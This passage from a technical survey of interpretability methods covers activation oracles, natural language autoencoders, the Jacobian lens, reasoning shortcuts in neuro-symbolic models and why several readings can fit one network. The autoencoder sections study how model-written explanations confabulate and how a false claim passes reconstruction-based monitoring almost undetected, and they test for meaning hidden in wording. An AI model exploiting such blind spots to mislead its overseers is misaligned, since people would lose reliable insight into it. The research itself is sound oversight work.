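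Oracles can also miss concepts that are present, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept, like a failed probe, doesn't show that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Explanations that rebuild the activation

Question-answering decoders need training examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid most of this requirement by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation vector h into an explanation, and a reconstructor turns the explanation back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards explanations that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

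The verbalizer is first trained on another language model's summaries of the text before each activation, because otherwise it produces nonsense. The fraction of variance explained in the activations was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after further training. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered this fraction only slightly, so the explanations probably don't depend on a code hidden in their wording.

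The explanations can also help change a model's behaviour. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyme, the explanation of its activations mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. This is evidence that some of the explanation described a plan the model used.

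Many individual claims are unreliable, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more accurate than names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked claims from four released autoencoders against the source texts. The texts contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims. Another model could still use the explanations to classify the texts with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy.

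A claim that the text doesn't support can still be right about the activation, which may encode, for example, a planned rhyme that hasn't been written yet. But some of the false claims were plainly invented, such as several incompatible names for the same person. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, confabulation and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

Reconstruction does little to prevent these errors because a mostly correct explanation can identify an activation despite a false detail. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by matching each explanation to one of 40 activations. The match was correct for 95.0 per cent of the original explanations and 94.9 per cent of versions with one false claim. The false claim increased the angle between the reconstructed and true activations by only 0.06 degrees, compared with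 23.86 degrees for an explanation of a different activation. Good reconstruction is therefore evidence for an explanation as a whole, but not for each sentence in it.

Other rewards may improve the explanations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded claims that the text supports. Adding this reward near the end of training made verifiable claims more accurate, but using it throughout made the explanations vague. They also found that longer training could reduce performance on some tests, such as identifying when a book was written, even while reconstruction improved.

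The best reported evidence that the explanations contain useful content comes from properties that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, couldn't report reliably, such as the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the essays. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the essays alone, so the clues were in the text. The verbalizer that wrote the explanations may therefore have inferred some of the answers itself instead of reading them from Qwen's activations.

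### Decoders after a change of basis

An activation-to-text decoder learns to describe vectors in one basis. Suppose someone rotates a model's residual stream by R and adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs stay the same. A decoder trained before the rotation now receives Rv instead of v. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation makes Rv almost perpendicular to v, so the decoder's descriptions will probably be meaningless.

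If R is known, multiplying each vector by Rᵀ undoes the transformation. Otherwise, the decoder must estimate R from paired activations or retrain the oracle. A natural language autoencoder also needs R applied to its reconstructed vectors, which leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

Oracles worked on fine-tuned copies without this adjustment, probably because fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations much less than training from a new random start does. They can also work despite some differences between layers. For example, Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoder was trained on layer 24 but recovered six secret words more reliably from an earlier layer.

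### Representations that a model can put into words

Another way to read an activation is to calculate which words it makes the model more likely to produce later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with a method they call the Jacobian lens. A small change to the residual stream at one layer and token affects the final layer at that token and all later ones. They calculate the matrix that describes this effect to first order, then average it over tokens and 1,000 texts:

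J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The word scores for an activation h are W N(Jh), where N is the final normalisation and W is the output matrix. Averaging J over many texts is meant to isolate the words that an activation generally makes more likely from those it makes more likely only in a particular text. The older logit lens uses W N(h), which assumes that directions have the same meaning at every layer.

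If researchers recompute the Jacobian lens after a rotation, it gives the same words as before. Its Jacobian J becomes RJRᵀ, and its two rotations cancel those of the activation and the adjusted output matrix.

Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own direction, a row of WJ. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums, with positive weights, of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance.

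To test what the J-space part of a concept's vector does, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They built each concept's vector from the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept. Only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical vector's variance lay in the J-space, but swapping that part for another item's moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent.

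The lens selects directions for their effect on words, which builds in some connection with verbal reports, so tests that don't rely on those reports are more informative. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5.

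The model can also use information without relying on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The swap made the model name a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but didn't stop it from continuing the passage in Spanish. A decoder that reads only the J-space would therefore miss much of what the model uses to write ordinary text.

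The lens also gives mostly unreadable results in the first third of the layers. This may be because those layers contain little that the model could report, or because an average linear effect is too crude to capture it.

### Concepts without a human name

The Jacobian lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so in its basic form it can't name a concept that takes a phrase to express. It instead returns a list of related words, which may be enough for a person to recognise the concept. Automated descriptions can be whole sentences, but the procedure produces one for every feature, even when no short description fits.

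A low score could mean that the language model described the feature badly, that the feature mixes several concepts, or that people have no words for what it represents. Trying more descriptions and looking for separate clusters among the inputs can help rule out the first two explanations.

If no description fits, a decoder can still report useful information about the feature:

- examples from the whole range of activations, with near misses that don't activate it
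- the effects of amplifying and suppressing it
- the closest available description, with its score and main exceptions

A new name can be shorthand for this information, but the examples have to define it. To test whether people can learn the concept, the decoder can show them some of the examples and ask them to sort new inputs. People who do this well have learned the concept, even if they can't explain it.

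Lisa Schut and colleagues tried something similar with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its activations and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four leading grandmasters became better at solving such positions after studying AlphaZero's moves. The sample was small, and practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that experts can learn some concepts from examples before anyone has named them.

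## Testing a reading against its rivals

A reading that assigns a concept to each part or direction of a representation can fit every output of the network and still be wrong.

### A wrong reading with no wrong outputs

Suppose a network takes two pictures as input, each showing a 0 or a 1, and computes the exclusive-or of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network has one neuron per picture, and a decoder has records of the neurons and the outputs but not of the pictures. One reading is that an active neuron means 1, and the rival reading is that it means 0.

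| Neurons | Digits if "on" means 1 | Exclusive-or | Digits if "on" means 0 | Exclusive-or | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| off, on | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on, off | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on, on | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both readings predict all four outputs, so a perfect fit doesn't prove that a reading is right. More records wouldn't help, because flipping both digits never changes whether they differ. If the network computed "and", which lacks this symmetry, the wrong reading would fail on two of the four rows.

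A single picture would settle the matter. The decoder could show the network a 1 and see whether the neuron turns on.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic models often have this problem. They use a neural network to extract concepts from an input and fixed logical rules to compute the output from those concepts. Training usually supplies the correct outputs but not the correct concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training outputs as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

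One of their examples is a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. The network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. The mistake becomes dangerous if an autonomous ambulance reuses these concepts with a new rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a shortcut that is a permutation. A programmer writes rules for adding two digits, with ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. The trained network may use the first ten for the right digit and the others for the left. Checking the sums can't detect this swap, because they are the same in either order.

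A decoder has the same problem when the only test of a reading is whether its named concepts, combined by a plausible rule, reproduce the network's outputs.

### Counting the readings that fit

Let g be the true values of all the concepts for one input, and β(g) the output that the rules give for them. A reading is a function α that replaces g with α(g). It fits the data if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the data. Marconato and colleagues count the functions that pass this test, assuming that each input determines its concepts and the concepts determine the output.

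The count is a product over outputs if the data contain every combination and α can be any function. If n combinations lead to an output, that output contributes a factor of nⁿ, because α can send each of the n combinations to any of the n without changing the output. For the exclusive-or of two bits, two combinations lead to each output, so the total is 2² × 2² = 16, and 15 of these readings are wrong. For three bits, the total is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. For BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 21 concepts, it has about 900 digits.

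A single reading fits only if each output comes from a single combination of concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) gives this as the condition for recovering the true concepts from the outputs. If some combinations never appear in the data, α has fewer equations to satisfy, so even more readings fit.

Extra requirements reduce the number of permissible readings. If the network must also rebuild its input from the concepts, no two combinations can have the same reading, so the number falls from nⁿ to n!. Each labelled combination has only one permissible reading. The architecture can also reduce the number, because in a network that processes each bit separately, one bit can't affect the reading of another.

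| Requirement | Fitting readings, two bits | Fitting readings, three bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 65,536 |
| Different combinations get different readings | 4 | 576 |
| One labelled combination per output | 4 | 4,096 |
| Both of these | 1 | 36 |
| A separate function for each bit | 2 | 4 |
| The same function for every bit | 2 | 1 |

If the same function applies to every bit, the only possible shortcut is to flip them all. With three bits, this changes their exclusive-or, so the outputs rule it out. With two bits, the exclusive-or stays the same, but one labelled bit is enough to identify the correct reading.

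### How well the remedies work

Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic models that apply their rules in different ways. DeepProbLog uses probabilistic logic, Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, and Semantic Loss penalises inconsistent predictions during training. The tasks were to compute the exclusive-or of three bits and to add two handwritten digits, and the training data included every combination. Among runs with nearly perfect outputs, all the exclusive-or runs and 83 to 100 per cent of the addition runs had learned a shortcut.

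Processing each bit or digit separately with the same function reduced these figures to zero. For addition, this happened because the data include pairs of equal digits. If the network assigns the same value to both 3s in "3 + 3" and the sum is 6, that value must be 3.

Shortcuts returned when the training data had gaps. In another addition task, the network was trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, and none mixed even and odd digits. The even pairs were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, in both orders. Reading the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 gives the same sums. A label for 4 rules this out, because 4 + 6 = 10 then determines 6, and 0 + 6 = 6 determines 0. Similarly, 4 + 8 = 12 determines 8, and 2 + 8 = 10 determines 2. A label for 9 does the same for the odd digits.

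The table shows the models' F1 scores for identifying the digits, where 100 is perfect. The entropy remedy rewards a model for using all ten digits equally often.

| Remedy, with each digit processed separately | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
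| Labels, entropy and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The scores for the sums were above 80 in every case, so they did little to reveal the bad concepts. The two labels should have been enough in theory, but training with them alone didn't find the right reading.

Adding a second task worked much better. In one experiment, the models received only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The sums also fit a reading of 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4, but the products don't, since 1 × 3 is 3 and that reading turns it into 0 × 4, which is 0. Models that learned only addition had concept scores of about 0, and those that learned both operations scored at least 98.

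Results on the driving scenes were weaker. Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score for driving decisions from 71.4 to 68.2. Poor annotations for some concepts contributed to the remaining mistakes.

More recent work tries to use fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) groups inputs around prototypes. It also shows that some labels are still necessary, because inputs that share a concept can form a perfect cluster but be given another concept's name. The August 2026 version of *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* still lists effective remedies that don't require much annotation as an open problem.

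Someone decoding a finished network can use the constraints behind these remedies to eliminate readings, even though they can't retrain the network. For instance, if the network uses a concept in two tasks, a reading of that concept has to fit both.

### When the rule is unknown

So far, the rule that connects concepts to outputs has been fixed. A decoder often has to work out the rule too, which allows more mistakes. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn both the concepts and the rule.

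In one example, a network has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs contain two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The network can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answer for every training pair, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

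Bortolotti and colleagues count a solution as correct if its concepts differ from the true ones only in order and by a reversible change to each concept's values, and if its rule undoes those differences. By this definition, the flipped reading of the exclusive-or network is correct, because exclusive-or gives the same result when both bits are flipped. A person names the concepts in a later step by comparing them with labelled examples. In their experiments, remedies that work with a fixed rule often failed when the network also had to learn the rule.

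### When names can transfer

Counting rival readings requires a definition of the right one. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues base theirs on transferring names from human concepts to the network's coordinates. They imagine a person with one knob for each concept, such as an object's colour or size, and a display of the coordinates. If turning the colour knob moves a coordinate, the person can call that coordinate "colour".

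Names transfer one to one if each coordinate depends on a single concept, apart from noise, and meets two conditions:

- As long as that concept stays fixed, turning the other knobs doesn't affect the coordinate.
- Turning the concept's knob up always moves the coordinate's average value in the same direction.

A rotated code generally fails the first condition because changing one concept moves several coordinates. A permuted code passes both conditions, and varying each concept shows which coordinate encodes it. A flipped concept also passes both, since its coordinate always falls as the concept increases. A coordinate that depends only on brightness but jumps up and down as brightness rises fails the second condition. Alignment is stronger than disentanglement, which requires only the first condition.

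Some concepts need several coordinates. A network might store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks in terms of horizontal and vertical position. Neither stored coordinate can be called "horizontal position", but the pair can be called "position". For a name to transfer to a block of coordinates like this, changes to other concepts must not affect the block, and the person must be able to predict how the block responds when the named concept changes. That ability depends on the person, so Marconato and colleagues suggest testing it with user studies.

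Causal links between concepts can make a network seem to mix them even when it represents each in separate coordinates. For example, heating a piece of metal also changes its colour, so raising the temperature moves the coordinates for both. To check whether the network mixes the two concepts, the decoder has to change the temperature while holding the colour fixed.

Labels alone don't ensure alignment. A network trained with labels for the shape and size of objects may still store some information about their position in the coordinates named "shape" and "size". We can detect this by testing whether the decoder can predict position from those coordinates.

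### Translating a model's variables

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a related test that compares two routes to an answer. In their example, a model describes each object by two numbers and produces one output. The decoder translates the first number as "one", the second as "red" and the output as "even".

For a zero that isn't red, the two numbers are (0, 0) and the model outputs 1, which translates to "even". We can also translate the numbers first, which gives "not one and not red", and ask a person whether the object is even. The person also concludes that it is. If translating the output and translating the numbers lead to the same answer for every input, the model is interpretable to that person under that translation.

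Agreement doesn't determine every name. In this example the second number has no effect on the output, so it could be translated as "large" just as well as "red". Barbiero and colleagues therefore add that a sound translation must apply to the same objects as the original. For example, "red" can be translated as the Latin "rubrum" (red), but not as "unum" (one).

Checking every input is usually impossible. Even an image of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ versions.

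### Newman and Putnam on structure

Philosophers had already asked whether structure can determine what words refer to. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations between its parts. Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know almost nothing except how many things exist. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, a collection of things can have every structure its size allows.

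The claim that some relation arranges three neurons in a chain is true of any neurons a, b and c, because we can define a relation that holds from a to b and from b to c. The claim becomes informative only when it specifies the relation, such as "sends its output to".

Showing only that some map connects a network's activations to an algorithm's variables does not distinguish that algorithm from its rivals. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an unrestricted map can align a network with any algorithm for its task.

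In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam's permutation argument is that what words refer to can change without changing the truth value of any sentence. Given any permutation P of the objects in the world, each name that referred to x is reinterpreted to refer to P(x), and each predicate that applied to x is reinterpreted to apply to P(x). If P exchanges a red brick and a tennis ball, "the brick" now refers to the tennis ball and "red" now applies to it, so "the brick is red" is still true.

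The two changes cancel, as they do when a permutation acts on both the activations and the weights of a network. In Putnam's example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, yet "a cat is on a mat" is true in the same possible circumstances as before.

### What causal links settle

A common reply is that words also get their meaning from causal links to things. People learn "brick" partly by seeing and handling bricks, and permuting names doesn't change which objects they handled. Putnam objected that a permutation can reinterpret the word "causes" too. His objection applies equally to every word in every language, so it isn't a reason to prefer one reading of a network over another.

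A decoder who controls the inputs can show the network a brick and see which neurons respond. This doesn't depend on what anyone calls the neurons. It rules out the flipped reading of the exclusive-or network and the swapped reading of the red and round neurons, but other rivals remain:

- **Concepts that occur together.** If all the warm-coloured objects in the data are red, a neuron for "warm-coloured" looks like one for "red". An orange object would distinguish them.
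- **Steps in one causal chain.** A neuron may track the colour of a surface, the light it reflects or the values of the pixels. Changing the lighting can separate some of these readings.
- **Concepts that no input can separate.** Quine's rabbit and undetached rabbit part always appear together. Choosing between them makes no difference to predictions about the network.
- **Intermediate steps.** Different algorithms can connect the same inputs to the same outputs.

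### How many explanations fit one network

Even a tiny network could compute the same function through many different intermediate steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. Many formulas give this function, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", and the researchers counted 56 that a network of this depth could implement if each neuron computed one simple gate.

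Their first search found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give all the correct outputs after everything else is removed. They then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logic gate that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such assignments on average, for a total of 45,543. The search ignored swaps of 0 and 1, so these aren't copies of the flipped reading.

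The second search started from two formulas and looked for neurons that could store their intermediate values. It tested each placement with the kind of activation swap used in distributed alignment search. Some placements of each formula passed every test, for a total of 159.

The first count probably overstates the ambiguity, because a circuit that works alone may not be the one the full network uses. This criticism doesn't apply to the 159 placements, which passed interventions on the network itself.

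As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, much as adding a second task reduces reasoning shortcuts.

Preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow them down to one. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but couldn't search its earlier layers. Nobody has made a comparable count for a language model, so it is unclear how much of the ambiguity remains at that scale.

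They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts and controls the behaviour of interest. That is reasonable for changing a known behaviour but riskier for predicting what the network will do in a new situation, because explanations that agreed on every earlier test may make different predictions there.

### A checklist

Five checks catch different errors. They work best if the decoder writes down the reading and its main rivals beforehand.

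1. Compare the best reading with the second best. Score versions with two names swapped, a sign flipped or a related concept in place of the chosen one. This catches symmetries and near-symmetries in the evidence. For the exclusive-or network the margin is zero, and in Lässig's experiments the correct order of the digits had a clear margin only in networks trained with dropout. Repeating the comparison on resampled data shows whether a small margin could be luck.

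2. Predict the activations for new inputs on which the readings disagree. This catches names that fit only because two concepts usually occur together. Random inputs may not be enough. If nine objects in ten are both red and round or neither, there is a 12 per cent chance that 20 random objects will all fit the swapped labels. One tennis ball is a better test.

3. Change one named part of the representation and predict the effect on the output. This catches concepts that are present but unused, and explanations that could solve the task but don't describe the network, a possibility that the DEERNet replica left open. If interventions also guided the search for the axis, as in distributed alignment search, the test needs new inputs.

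4. Repeat the work with different random seeds, for the decoding method and, if possible, for the network. This catches readings that depend on an accident of one run. It doesn't catch an error that every run shares, such as a shortcut that the task always encourages.

5. Run the whole procedure on scrambled controls. Shuffling the concept labels catches a decoder that memorises its examples, and randomising the network's weights catches one that finds the concept in the input without any help from training.
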